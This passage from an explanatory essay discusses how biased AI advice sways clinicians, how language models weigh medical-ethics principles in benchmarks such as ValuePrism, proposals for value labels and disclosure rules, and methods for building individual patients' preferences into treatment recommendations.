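An older experiment, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), tested biased advice with 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether he was White or African-American, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

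Some participants received no advice. Others saw advice from GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers had trained either to treat the groups equally or to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Training on 2,000 short sentences was enough to create the bias. The advice either recommended calling the police or flagged a risk of violence.

Without advice, clinicians were no more likely to call the police for African-American men than for White men. When they saw the biased recommendations, the odds that they would call the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for White men. For example, if they called the police for 30% of White men, they would call for about 40% of African-American men. The odds for Muslim men were 1.49 times as high as for the others. Clinical expertise gave little protection, since people without clinical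 training reacted in much the same way.

The same biased model produced no clear racial difference in clinicians' decisions when its output appeared as a flag. The odds ratio was 1.12, but its confidence interval (0.76 to 1.65) includes the 1.54 found for recommendations. There is stronger evidence that people follow flags less than recommendations. A biased recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that clinicians would do so, while a biased flag had no detectable effect.

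Flags also reduced the influence of good advice. When the model was unbiased, a recommendation multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74, and a flag multiplied them by 1.57. A hospital that switches from recommendations to flags may therefore lose some of the benefit of an accurate model in return for protection against a biased one. This trade is worthwhile when the right action depends on the patient's values, because the model's recommendation would have reflected someone else's priorities anyway. It is less worthwhile in an emergency such as a heart attack, where nearly every patient wants the same thing.

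A flag also involves a value judgement, because somebody has to decide how high the risk of violence must be before it appears. They must weigh the danger to ambulance crews against the danger that police pose to a man in crisis. *Owning Decisions* argues more generally that a program that only describes a situation leaves more of the value judgements to people, but can still favour certain goals.

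Explanations seem to offer clinicians limited protection from biased AI recommendations. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations, some with visual explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that the bias lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and that the explanations did not remove the effect. Explanations may add little even when the AI is helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when explanations were added, but the further gain was not statistically significant.

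The AI models in the 2022 and 2023 experiments are long obsolete, but people may still readily follow confident advice. Today's models are right more often, so doctors have good reason to trust them but get less practice at noticing their errors.

### When a clinician rejects the advice

Clinicians can override the program when they disagree with its advice. Overrides can protect patients from a bad recommendation, but they can also replace good advice with a doctor's mistake. According to *AI Consilium*, a randomised trial in 2026 found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Yet doctors working with the AI were not reliably better than the AI alone, and they seem to have added about as many errors as they corrected.

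However, a score for diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure whether a doctor honoured a patient's wishes. Suppose a program recommends treatment for Ruth, Clara and Nadia, and their doctors all override it. Ruth's doctor misjudged the risk, Clara's learned from her that she couldn't risk a tremor, and Nadia's took less trouble over her. The hospital's record is the same in all three cases.

To tell these cases apart, the hospital would need to record the program's estimate and the threshold it applied, as the doctor saw them. It would also need the doctor's own estimate, preferably made before the advice appeared, as in Goh and colleagues' trial. A doctor who wrote down 5% disagreed with the program about the facts, and the hospital can compare many such estimates with what happened to patients. That comparison needs care, because a treated patient who stays well might have stayed well without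 treatment.

For Clara, the record would need to show what her doctor told her about the options and what she said mattered to her. "Patient declined" is not enough, because she may have declined after the doctor exaggerated the side effects, or the doctor may have written that to end the discussion. Clara's own account, entered before she saw any recommendation, would be better evidence, particularly if she could read and correct what the doctor wrote about her.

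Nadia's doctor is unlikely to write down a prejudice, or even to know about it, so the hospital can't find it in a single record and has to compare groups of patients. For example, the program might recommend treatment for 100 White and 100 Black patients with similar risks, and doctors might override it for 10 of the White patients and 20 of the Black patients. If 8 of the overridden patients in each group had refused the treatment, 2 overrides among the White patients and 12 among the Black patients are unexplained, which is a strong reason to investigate. If 18 of the Black patients had refused, only 2 overrides in each group are unexplained, but the hospital should still ask why so many more Black patients refused, and whether doctors had described the treatment to both groups in the same way.

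Doctors would have to record the same things when they accept the advice. Otherwise the hospital would never learn about a patient like Clara whose doctor followed the program without asking her. Recording this for every decision would take too much time, but a hospital could do it for a random sample and for decisions where patients' values often change the answer.

The reasons matter even more if developers use overrides to retrain the program. A developer who treats every override as a correction would train the program to underestimate Ruth's risk and to withhold treatment from patients like Nadia. From Clara's case, it would also learn that people with a 15% risk should go untreated, instead of learning to ask them about the tremor.

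## Measuring and disclosing the values in language models' medical advice

GPT-4's two answers about growth hormone showed that instructions can change a language model's priorities. In 2026, researchers measured two things those answers did not show: which priorities a model has when nobody assigns it a role, and how much its advice changes when a patient says what matters to her. Others have proposed putting the results on a label.

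### Fifty dilemmas

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, built a test called ValuePrism from 50 medical dilemmas. Each describes a patient and offers two courses of action, both meant to be medically and legally defensible. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks has been on a ventilator for two days and has severe bleeding on both sides of the brain. She might survive, possibly with severe disability. Her parents want all life-sustaining treatment to continue, but several clinicians think the procedures are disproportionate. The options are to insert a new line and continue intensive care, or to take her off the ventilator that day and keep her comfortable.

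GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from dilemmas in the medical literature, and physicians reviewed 110 of the drafts. They rejected 60, often because the answer depended on medical evidence or on who had the capacity or authority to decide. They edited 24 of the 50 they kept. Tags record whether each option promotes, violates or does not affect each of the four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. Neither option is allowed to be better on every principle.

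Twelve models, instructed to act as an experienced physician advising a patient, answered every case ten times in January 2026. Twenty-five US physicians answered every case once, and neither group was shown the tags.

### From answers to weights

One of the cases is a psychiatric emergency, in which the physician can hold the patient in hospital against the patient's will or discharge them. The hold promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence and violates autonomy and justice. Count +1 for each principle an option promotes and −1 for each it violates, and suppose that discharge has exactly the opposite tags. Subtracting the scores for discharge from those for the hold gives +2 for beneficence and nonmaleficence, and −2 for autonomy and justice. The statistical model is then

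ln(chance of hold / chance of discharge) = 2 × (w_B + w_N − w_A − w_J)

where each w is the weight a respondent gives to the principle with that initial. This is the same kind of formula as the Bradley–Terry model for kidney patients, with principles in place of years and children. A computer finds the four weights that best fit a respondent's answers to all 50 cases, then converts them into shares that add up to 100%:

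share of a principle = e^(w / 0.262) / (sum of the same expression for all four)

The researchers chose 0.262 because it came closest to recovering the known priorities of 500 simulated respondents. The table shows the results for the pooled physicians and six of the models.

| Respondent | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
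| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

Only the differences between the weights matter in the psychiatric case, so we can set the weight for autonomy at zero. GPT-5.2's shares then imply weights of 0.63 for beneficence, 0.18 for nonmaleficence and 0.22 for justice. The right-hand side is 2 × (0.63 + 0.18 − 0 − 0.22) = 1.18, which gives a 76% chance of recommending the hold. The physicians' shares give a chance of about 46%.

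These percentages describe a leaning across many cases and poorly predict any single answer. In 80% of the cases, GPT-5.2 gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten, so in most cases its chance of choosing a given option was close to 0% or 100%.

### Steady answers where physicians split

The other models were about as consistent. In at least half of the cases, 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times. The physicians, by contrast, split 18 to 7 in the median case, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. Models were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most. When the researchers dropped the instruction to pick one option, the ten models they could retest still picked one in 99% of their answers.

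Chandak and colleagues count this as a failure of what they call distributional pluralism. If physicians split 55 to 45, a model with this property would split its answers in about the same proportions. This seems an odd property to want in an adviser, because a program that held 55 patients and discharged 45 identical ones at random would be treating them differently for no reason. The triage studies rightly treated such inconsistency as a fault. The comparison is also between one model asked ten times and 25 people asked once each, and a single physician asked ten times might well have been just as consistent.

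Scale is a stronger concern, because a hospital that installs one model applies the same priorities to all its patients. The 12 models' profiles differed from each other about as much as the physicians' did, but that variety is little help to a patient whose care involves only one model. The researchers suggest that a jury of several models could restore some variety. But all 12 gave autonomy a smaller share than the pooled physicians did, so a vote among them would probably do the same.

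For a patient like Clara, it matters more whether the advice changes with what she wants. In a further experiment on three models, the researchers rewrote the value-laden phrases in each case. Running the original text again changed 3% of answers, and rewording a phrase without changing its meaning changed fewer than 9%. Reversing the meaning, for instance by having the patient prefer the other treatment, changed 23%. The models were responding to content more than to wording, but about three-quarters of their recommendations stayed the same after a reversal. Not every reversed phrase was about the patient's wishes, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the models would override a patient.

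### How much weight autonomy gets

Four of the 12 models (GPT-5.2, Kimi K2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro) had profiles further from the pooled physicians than about 95% of individual physicians are from their colleagues. These four gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8% of the weight, while the physicians gave it 43.7%. Six of the models gave autonomy a smaller share than any of the 25 physicians, whose shares ranged from 16.7% to 81.3%.

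The effect of a low autonomy share on patients depends on how the tags define beneficence. An option promotes beneficence if it advances the patient's well-being or "best medical interest", and whoever writes the tags decides what that interest is. If Clara's choice between two courses of chemotherapy were in the set, course A would probably be tagged as promoting beneficence because it prevents more recurrences, and respecting her choice of course B would be tagged as promoting autonomy. A model that gives beneficence eleven times the share of autonomy, as GPT-5.2 did, would tend to recommend A. This would repeat the mistake of the doctor who never asked about her hands, even though this time she has said what she wants.

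The percentages are less reliable than they appear. The physicians were unpaid volunteers whom the researchers approached directly, mainly at academic medical centres, so it is unclear how well they represent American doctors. They were also answering a survey, and doctors may defer to patients more readily in a survey than when treating them.

The tags are a bigger problem. Eight physicians who had helped build the test tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, and pairs of them agreed on only 59% of tags on average. Most disagreements were about whether an option affected a principle at all. In the newborn's case, for example, a tagger has to decide whether granting the parents' request counts as respecting the baby's autonomy. When the researchers refitted the weights with the new tags, the top principle stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, and the full ranking for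 only 2. I would put little trust in a claim such as "Claude Opus 4.5 puts avoiding harm first".

The comparison with physicians held up better. GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the panel, and Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were still the closest. When a different statistical method was applied to the original tags, the physicians' share for autonomy rose to 55.8% and the number of models that were probable outliers rose from four to eight.

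Profiles also change between versions. When the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, its share for autonomy was 12.0%, about twice that of GPT-5.2, and its overall profile fell just inside the physicians' range. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since then.

### What a stated preference changes

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) kept the patient the same and changed what the patient wanted, whereas the identity-swap tests changed who the patient was. The study used two cases drawn from notes on patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

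Basu added one of 13 statements to each case. One gave no preference, and the other 12 formed opposite pairs on six subjects: how much say the patient wanted, quality versus length of life, risk, the burden of treatment, cost, and natural remedies. A patient might say, "Quality of life matters more than length of life". Four models answered each version once and rated their recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

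| Model | Rating with no preference stated | Average shift in points | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |

The last column covers the eight statements for which Basu had predicted a direction. Whenever a patient stated a preference, every model reported that it had acknowledged the patient's values, but the advice moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. The largest possible shift is 4 points, so this is 13% to 27% of the maximum, which matches the index of 0.13 to 0.27 that Basu reports. (The paper elsewhere puts the shift at 3% to 7%, which conflicts with its own index.)

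ValuePrism shows a similar gap between the values models discuss and what they recommend. On average, the models' answers mentioned 86% of the principles at stake, counting both sides of the dilemma equally, but the models nearly always made the same recommendation. A doctor therefore can't infer from a thoughtful paragraph about a patient's wishes that those wishes affected the advice.

A small shift isn't always a fault. Four of the 12 preferences, those about having a say and about the burden of treatment, were not expected to make the advice more or less aggressive. Some models also had little room to shift. Gemini 3 Pro shifted by two points for patients who wanted to live as long as possible and not at all for those who put quality of life first. It started at 2, one point from the bottom of the scale, so patients who put quality of life first may already have been getting advice that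 suited them.

The default therefore matters as much as the shift. GPT-5.2's advice shifted by an average of one point for patients who put quality of life first. If the shift was downward, as expected, its advice ended at about 2.5, still more aggressive than what Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro recommended to patients who had expressed no preference. GPT-5.2's default was also higher for the patient with chest discomfort (4) than for the patient with cancer (3).

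This pilot study used only two cases. No clinician checked the models' ratings of their own advice, and a 3 from one model may be equivalent to a 2 from another. Nobody judged whether any recommendation suited the patient.

Basu also tested six changes to the prompt, using only GPT-5.2 and the heart case. With the ordinary prompt, 4 of the 8 predicted shifts went in the right direction, and the average shift was about 0.7 points. Two changes raised these figures to 5 of 8 and about 0.9 points. One had the model score each treatment against several criteria in a table, and the other had it state its default leanings before giving advice. Asking what the model would recommend to a patient with the opposite values increased the average shift by the same amount but did not move more shifts in the right direction. Giving the model worked examples had the same result, even though one example stated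 that patients who put quality of life first should get less aggressive care.

Asking the model to list the patient's values before giving advice made the average shift slightly smaller. In the remaining version, a second prompt checked the advice against those values, but the recommendation was not revised in response, so the check could not improve it. None of the six differences was statistically significant, and an improvement from 4 to 5 out of 8 is a change in one answer. Basu suspects that prompts alone won't close the gap and that developers may have to change how they train the models.

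### A label for values

If models favour different values before the patient has said anything, the people who use them have reason to want to know. In 2026, Goldberg and colleagues proposed in *NEJM AI* that clinical AI carry a "Values In the Model" label. The proposal came out of a project on responsible AI in health care, whose participants from the HMS Center for Bioethics had met the previous September with specialists in law, policy and patient advocacy.

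*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a summary of the proposal, describes a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns a fee for each procedure recommends an MRI scan to rule out rare but serious causes. A system tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and suggests physical therapy could speed his recovery. Doctors could defend either recommendation, and the man can't tell from the screen that one brings the hospital income and the other saves the insurer money.

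The made-up example reflects real incentives. Isaac Kohane, who led the proposal, says in NEJM AI's *What Values are in AI?* (2025) that AI is spreading fastest in reimbursement, meaning billing and payment. Organisations that already use AI to bring in more money or pay out less have a reason to want clinical advice that serves the same goal.

The other example is a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia. She refuses supplements and has not eaten more over the past 24 hours, though her weight is stable. Asked whether to place a feeding tube against her will, 47% of clinicians put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing imminent harm first. Fourteen language models also gave differing answers. Some favoured the tube, others favoured deferring to her or waiting, and some mentioned legal liability.

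The label would separate two kinds of values. Allocative values, as in the back pain case, concern money, business models and the use of shared resources. Individual-care values, as in the feeding tube case, concern trade-offs within one patient's care. The separation is useful because an insurer has some authority over which scans it pays for, but none over what the man with back pain hears about his back. A label could at least show him whether the advice to wait takes cost into account.

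The feeding tube is a less convincing example because anorexia can impair a person's capacity to make decisions about food. If the woman has that capacity, there is a strong case for respecting her refusal, but if she lacks it, her refusal doesn't carry its usual authority. ValuePrism's reviewers excluded cases that depended on capacity for this reason. Some of the disagreement among the clinicians may have been about her state of mind rather than the value of autonomy.

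### What would go on it

Part of the label would come from the developer, who would have to disclose any deliberate tuning, such as training a system to recommend more procedures. The rest would come from testing the system on a large library of cases like those in ValuePrism. The results would show whether it tends towards aggressive or conservative treatment, how it weighs autonomy against preventing harm, and how much weight it gives to saving resources. Testers would have to keep replacing the cases, because published ones end up in developers' training data.

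The measurements so far suggest that labelling a model with one overall score for aggressiveness could mislead users in both cardiology and oncology, because GPT-5.2 had different defaults for the heart and cancer patients. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers changed, so a label can also go out of date with the next version. Since instructions can change a model's priorities, somebody has to test both the installed product and the underlying model.

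Inferred weights also seem too unstable to publish. Re-annotating the cases changed the inferred top priority for half the models. It would be safer to publish what the system recommended in recognisable cases and how often. A doctor could read, for example, that a program chose chemotherapy over comfort care in nine cases out of ten, a finding that doesn't depend on how anyone annotated the cases.

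Even a good label is of limited use. It could help a hospital choose between products, or remind an oncologist that a program's advice favours survival. But Clara would still get the wrong recommendation unless somebody also asked about her work. No trial has tested whether such labels change what doctors recommend or what patients choose.

### Whose answers to compare with

ValuePrism treats a model as well calibrated if its profile falls within the range of the physicians' profiles. A profile outside that range is a reasonable warning sign. If a model gives patients' wishes less weight than every doctor on a panel does, a hospital should find out why before installing it.

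Physicians are a poor target for a model to match. They misjudge what patients want, specialists favour their own treatments, and practice styles differ by region. A model that consistently follows physicians can also make a common habit universal. If it followed the majority of cardiologists in the survey by Cutler and colleagues, it would go against the guidelines and recommend a defibrillator to every patient like the 75-year-old, including those whose own cardiologist would not have recommended one.

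Agreement with experts on average can also hide a disagreement about values. In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare the blood sugar records of simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. They checked the rankings against an index that experts had built from clinicians' views about which readings are worse. Newer models matched the index better than older ones, but some still weighed slightly low sugar against slightly high sugar differently from the index. A patient who drives for a living and fears low blood sugar at the wheel might disagree with both the models and the index.

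Nursing has its own benchmark, *NurValues*, which draws on international nursing codes and tests models on altruism, human dignity, integrity, justice and professionalism. Values may also differ between countries, and ValuePrism's cases come mostly from American bioethics. Harvard Magazine reports that an audience member at a conference asked Kohane whether medical AI should reflect local laws and social norms.

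Goldberg and colleagues propose collecting the views of clinicians, patients, insurers, ethicists and others on the same cases and reporting them separately. A label might then show that a system's advice matches the views of most insurers and conflicts with those of most patients, which is much more informative than a single score against physicians. But this still compares the system with a majority. Most patients might accept numb hands for a better chance against cancer, and advice based on that preference would be wrong for Clara.

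For a patient's own treatment, then, I think no group's average is the right target. A better test would give a model many patients who differ only in what they want, as Basu did, and have people check whether the advice each patient received fits what that patient wants. Physicians would still need to judge whether the medical facts in the advice are right.

### What developers have to disclose

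The nearest thing the United States has to a label for clinical AI is about to disappear. Since January 2025, certified health-record software that comes with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and funded it, which patients it is for, its known risks, the data it learned from and how well it performs. The list also covers what developers did to make the tool fair, but not how the tool weighs a longer life against side effects, or a missed illness against a false alarm, though the funder's name might have hinted at this.

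The federal office that wrote these requirements finalised a rule in October 2026 that removes them, along with a duty to manage the tools' risks. The rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, with a few provisions following on 1 January 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). The office had proposed to drop 34 of its 60 criteria for certifying software (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). The final rule drops 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026), but it still removes the requirements for AI.

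Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that one of the office's reasons was that nobody had shown the disclosures to be clinically useful. Another was the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In a letter to the office about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label. The objection about usefulness deserves an answer because it would also apply to a label for values, which, like the list of 31 items, would help only if somebody read it and acted on it.

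Other US rules address the problem indirectly. A 2024 federal civil-rights rule required hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in decision-support tools. That could help Nadia, but the rule wouldn't cover a tool that ignores everyone's wishes equally, because such a tool doesn't discriminate. The FDA's condition that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation might be read broadly enough to cover a hidden weighting, but it doesn't mention values.

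The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer, because it requires developers of high-risk systems, a category that includes many AI medical devices, to document what a system is designed to optimise and explain their main design choices. An official who read such a file on Watson for Oncology could have learned that it ranked treatments by disease-free survival. But the file is for regulators and the bodies that certify devices. Hospitals receive instructions, which must cover matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy, risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. These duties were not due to apply to medical devices before August 2027. Developers of general-purpose language models already have to keep similar documentation, which the EU's AI Office can ask to see.

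Neither US federal rules nor the AI Act requires anyone to tell a doctor or patient how a system weighs one outcome against another. The disclosures that reach users cover data, performance, risk and fairness.

### Patients' rights

The legal scholar Susan Wolf, a co-author of the label proposal, thinks existing law already applies to hidden values. At an *NEJM AI* event in April 2026, she argued for testing whether AI systems are consistent with patients' existing rights. The University of Minnesota's *Use of AI in Healthcare Decisions Could Violate Patient Rights* summarises her argument that discussions of law and medical AI too often ignore the law "baked into" the tools. In her view, doctors and hospitals may violate patients' rights by using a tool that favours outcomes that override patients' preferences, or that skips steps required by law and ethics.

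Suppose Clara's oncologist relies on a program that lists only course A. The law of informed consent generally requires a doctor to describe the reasonable alternatives, so the oncologist has probably failed her, even if the developer met every disclosure rule. This gives Wolf's approach an advantage over a label, because the duty already exists and a particular person or hospital is accountable for it.

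But Clara can't complain about an option she never learned of. American states also differ over how much a doctor must disclose. Some require what a reasonable patient would want to know, and others require what reasonable doctors usually tell their patients. Under the second standard, it would be hard to fault a program that had accurately learned doctors' habits.

Rights also leave many conflicts unresolved. Because ValuePrism's cases are meant to have two lawful options, a model could give autonomy 6% of the weight without ever recommending anything illegal. A test of patients' rights would need cases in which one option is illegal, such as giving Esther a transfusion after her informed refusal. A model should get all of those cases right, regardless of how a panel of physicians might vote.

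## Building a patient's values into a recommendation

To give Ruth and Clara different advice, a system needs information about what each of them wants. In the most demanding methods, the patient puts a number on every outcome. In shorter ones, she says only how she feels about two kinds of mistake, and in some she says nothing in advance and chooses from several treatments. An unconscious patient can't do any of this, so somebody else has to guess what she would want.

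### Putting numbers on outcomes

The easiest way to measure a utility is with a rating scale. Clara, the violinist choosing between two courses of chemotherapy, might mark numb hands at 70 on a line from 0 (death) to 100 (perfect health), which gives a utility of 0.70. Yu and colleagues note that such scales are intuitive but make it hard to account for uncertainty, which nearly every treatment involves. Clara also gives up nothing by choosing a low mark, so the mark doesn't show what she would sacrifice to keep the feeling in her hands.

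In a time trade-off, patients state directly how much of their remaining life they would give up for good health. Suppose Clara expects to live another 20 years with numb hands. If she would accept 18 years in good health instead, but no fewer, the utility of living with numb hands is 18/20, or 0.90.

The standard gamble replaces lost years with a risk of death. Clara imagines choosing between numb hands for certain and a treatment that restores full health with probability p but otherwise kills her. At a p of 99% she takes the gamble, and at 80% she refuses it. The interviewer keeps changing p until she can't decide, say at 90%. With full health at 1 and death at 0, the gamble is worth

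0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90

Clara finds numb hands as good as this gamble, so their utility is 0.90, a loss of 0.10. Suppose that in a second gamble, about the cancer coming back, she is undecided at 80%. A recurrence then has a utility of 0.80, a loss of 0.20. Numb hands are half as bad for her as a recurrence, so the weight w from the earlier comparison of the two courses is 0.5. Course A, which prevents more recurrences but causes numb hands more often, is right only if w is below 0.2, so Clara should have course B.

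If Clara had stopped at 97% in the first gamble, the loss from numb hands would be only 0.03, w would be 0.15 and course A would score higher. A seven-point difference in one answer reverses the recommendation, and few people have thought about such a question before.

The wording can easily cause a difference of that size. An interviewer can describe the same gamble as a 90% chance of living or a 10% chance of dying, and a similar change of wording altered about a quarter of people's choices in the lung cancer experiment described earlier. In a time trade-off, "18 healthy years" sounds better than "giving up two years". A mark on a rating scale depends on what else is on the list, since numb hands look mild next to a stroke and serious next to a rash. The answers also reflect people's attitudes to risk and to the future. Somebody who hates risking her life will refuse most gambles, however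 much she minds the numbness, and somebody who cares little about distant years will give them up for a small improvement in health.

A discrete choice experiment presents pairs of treatments that differ in several ways at once. Instead of asking the patient for numbers, it uses a model to infer her weights from her choices, as in the kidney studies. Asking many questions averages out some of the inconsistency, but close calls remain a problem, as they were in those studies. The choice of features also limits what the questions can reveal. If none of the pairs mentions hands, Clara's choices won't show that hands matter to her, however many questions she answers.

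Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested how many such questions GPT-4 needs in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* They created 50 artificial patients from the answers of real people who had had cancer. Each made 48 choices between two treatments, which varied in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient. After reading 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. Its accuracy was 53% with 5 examples, barely better than chance, and 64% with 10. Adding more examples after that helped little.

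GPT-4 did better when the two treatments were clearly different, so it did worst when they were similar, which is when a patient would most want help. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* adds that the accuracy of about 70% comes from data in which patients had similar preferences. A model can do well on such data by learning what most people want, which would not help Clara.

Researchers can also estimate a patient's preferences from a questionnaire. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) uses this approach to weigh several outcomes in rules for treatment over time. One example is opioid prescribing, where a program designed only to relieve pain would leave out everything else the patient cares about. The method uses item response models, which examiners use to estimate a student's ability from questions of varying difficulty. It treats each answer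 as an imperfect sign of an underlying preference, so one careless answer has a limited effect on the estimate, though the estimate still depends on the questionnaire including the right questions.

Because individual interviews take so long, researchers often survey a sample of the population and apply the average utilities to everyone. Yu and colleagues point out that a person's utility may differ from the group's. Averages can be reasonable for a national screening policy, but a recommendation for Clara based on them would reflect the priorities of people who don't play the violin.

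### A cut-off for each patient

Screening requires less detail because only two mistakes are possible: a patient without cancer has a needless follow-up procedure, or a patient with cancer gets no follow-up after her scan and the cancer is missed. In 2022 the philosophers Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel and Anya Plutynski and the imaging researcher Abhinav Jha argued that software should not set the same balance between these mistakes for every patient. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) summarises their proposal.

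Many programs that read scans calculate a probability of cancer, but the doctor may see only a recommendation, which appears when the probability passes a cut-off that the programmers chose. Birch and his co-authors would either give the doctor the probability or have the program combine it with the patient's values. To learn those values, the clinic would give her a short questionnaire before the scan, like the ones financial advisers use to find out how much risk an investor will accept. She might say whether she would rather risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumour than miss a dangerous one.

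The threshold formula converts such attitudes into cut-offs. Suppose one woman considers a missed cancer 49 times as bad as a needless biopsy, and another considers it 19 times as bad. Their cut-offs are 1/50 and 1/20, or 2% and 5%. If each has a 3% probability of cancer after her scan, the first should have a biopsy and the second should not.

Stanford HAI suggests a cut-off of 90% or more for a patient who wants to avoid treatment. By the same formula, that cut-off implies that she considers a needless procedure at least nine times as bad as a missed cancer, which hardly anyone does. The number is only an illustration, but it shows how easily a plausible cut-off can misrepresent a patient. Somebody also has to decide whether "strongly agree" on the questionnaire means 2% or 5%, which is another value judgement.

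Patients may not know about overdiagnosis, the discovery of cancers that would never have caused trouble, and so can't judge what counts as a needless procedure. They may also feel differently on a particular occasion, so the questionnaire needs a way to record exceptions. Some patients will have no view or prefer not to give one, so the program needs a default. If the training data are sparse, the program should report a range, because a single figure would suggest too much precision. According to Stanford HAI, focus groups of patients at Stanford and Washington University rejected systems that left the doctor out, even if those systems took their values into account.

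Developers can prepare for different thresholds without interviewing anyone. Yu and colleagues mention decision curve analysis, which evaluates a model across a range of thresholds. It weights each false alarm by p*/(1 − p*), which equals H/B, and subtracts the weighted total from the number of correct alarms. Suppose a program's alerts find 10 cancers among 1,000 women and send 190 healthy women for biopsies. For a woman whose values put her threshold at 5%, the net benefit is 10 − 190/19 = 0, so the program is no better than recalling nobody. For a woman whose threshold is 2%, the same alerts are useful, with a net benefit of 10 − 190/49, or about 6.

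### Several options instead of one

A system can require even less from the patient beforehand if it recommends several treatments and leaves the choice to her and her doctor. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020) presents an algorithm that learns such sets of treatments. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from records which sequence of actions leads to the most reward. If survival is the only reward, many treatments may score almost equally well but differ in ways the reward doesn't measure, such as pain or time in hospital. An ordinary reinforcement learning program would recommend only the one with the highest score.

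The algorithm uses temporal difference learning to estimate the total future reward for each treatment, revising the estimate for one step based on what happens at the next. It then keeps every treatment whose estimate is close enough to the best. If the best option gives an 80% chance of survival and the margin is a twentieth of that, the algorithm keeps treatments that give at least 76%. Because patients need a series of decisions, a treatment must remain nearly as good whichever acceptable option the doctor chooses later. The algorithm would reject a treatment that gives 78% only if every later choice is the best one.

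The seemingly technical choice of margin would determine whether Clara hears of course B. Course A keeps 60% of patients free of disease and course B keeps 55%. With a margin of a tenth, the program includes any course above 54%, so both appear. With a margin of a twentieth, the limit is 57%, and the program drops course B before anyone has asked Clara about her hands.

Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, build sets for a different reason. Their programs return several treatments when the data can't show which is best, so a larger set means more doubt. One of their two methods extends "learning to defer", in which a program passes uncertain cases to a person. The other, a conformal method, uses cases held back from training to work out how large the sets must be to contain the right answer with a chosen frequency. This is harder for treatments than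 for diagnoses, because each patient receives only one treatment, so nobody sees how the others would have turned out.

A set of treatments that reflects statistical doubt helps an honest doctor admit ignorance, but it doesn't reliably protect a patient's values. If a very large trial proved beyond doubt that course A prevents more recurrences, the set would shrink to course A, even though course B would still be better for Clara. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues recognise that how useful a set is depends on how people choose from it, and they model that choice. If most doctors take the first treatment on the list, the set works much like a single recommendation.

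A safer rule for preference-sensitive decisions would remove a treatment only if another is at least as good in every respect that matters to patients and better in at least one. A third course that left 50% of patients free of disease and 30% with numb hands could be removed, because course A leaves more patients free of disease and no more with numb hands. Courses A and B would both stay, and the screen would show Clara that, per 100 patients, course B leads to 5 more recurrences and course A to 25 more cases of numb hands. The rule needs no weights, although somebody still has to decide which outcomes to compare.

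### How well relatives guess

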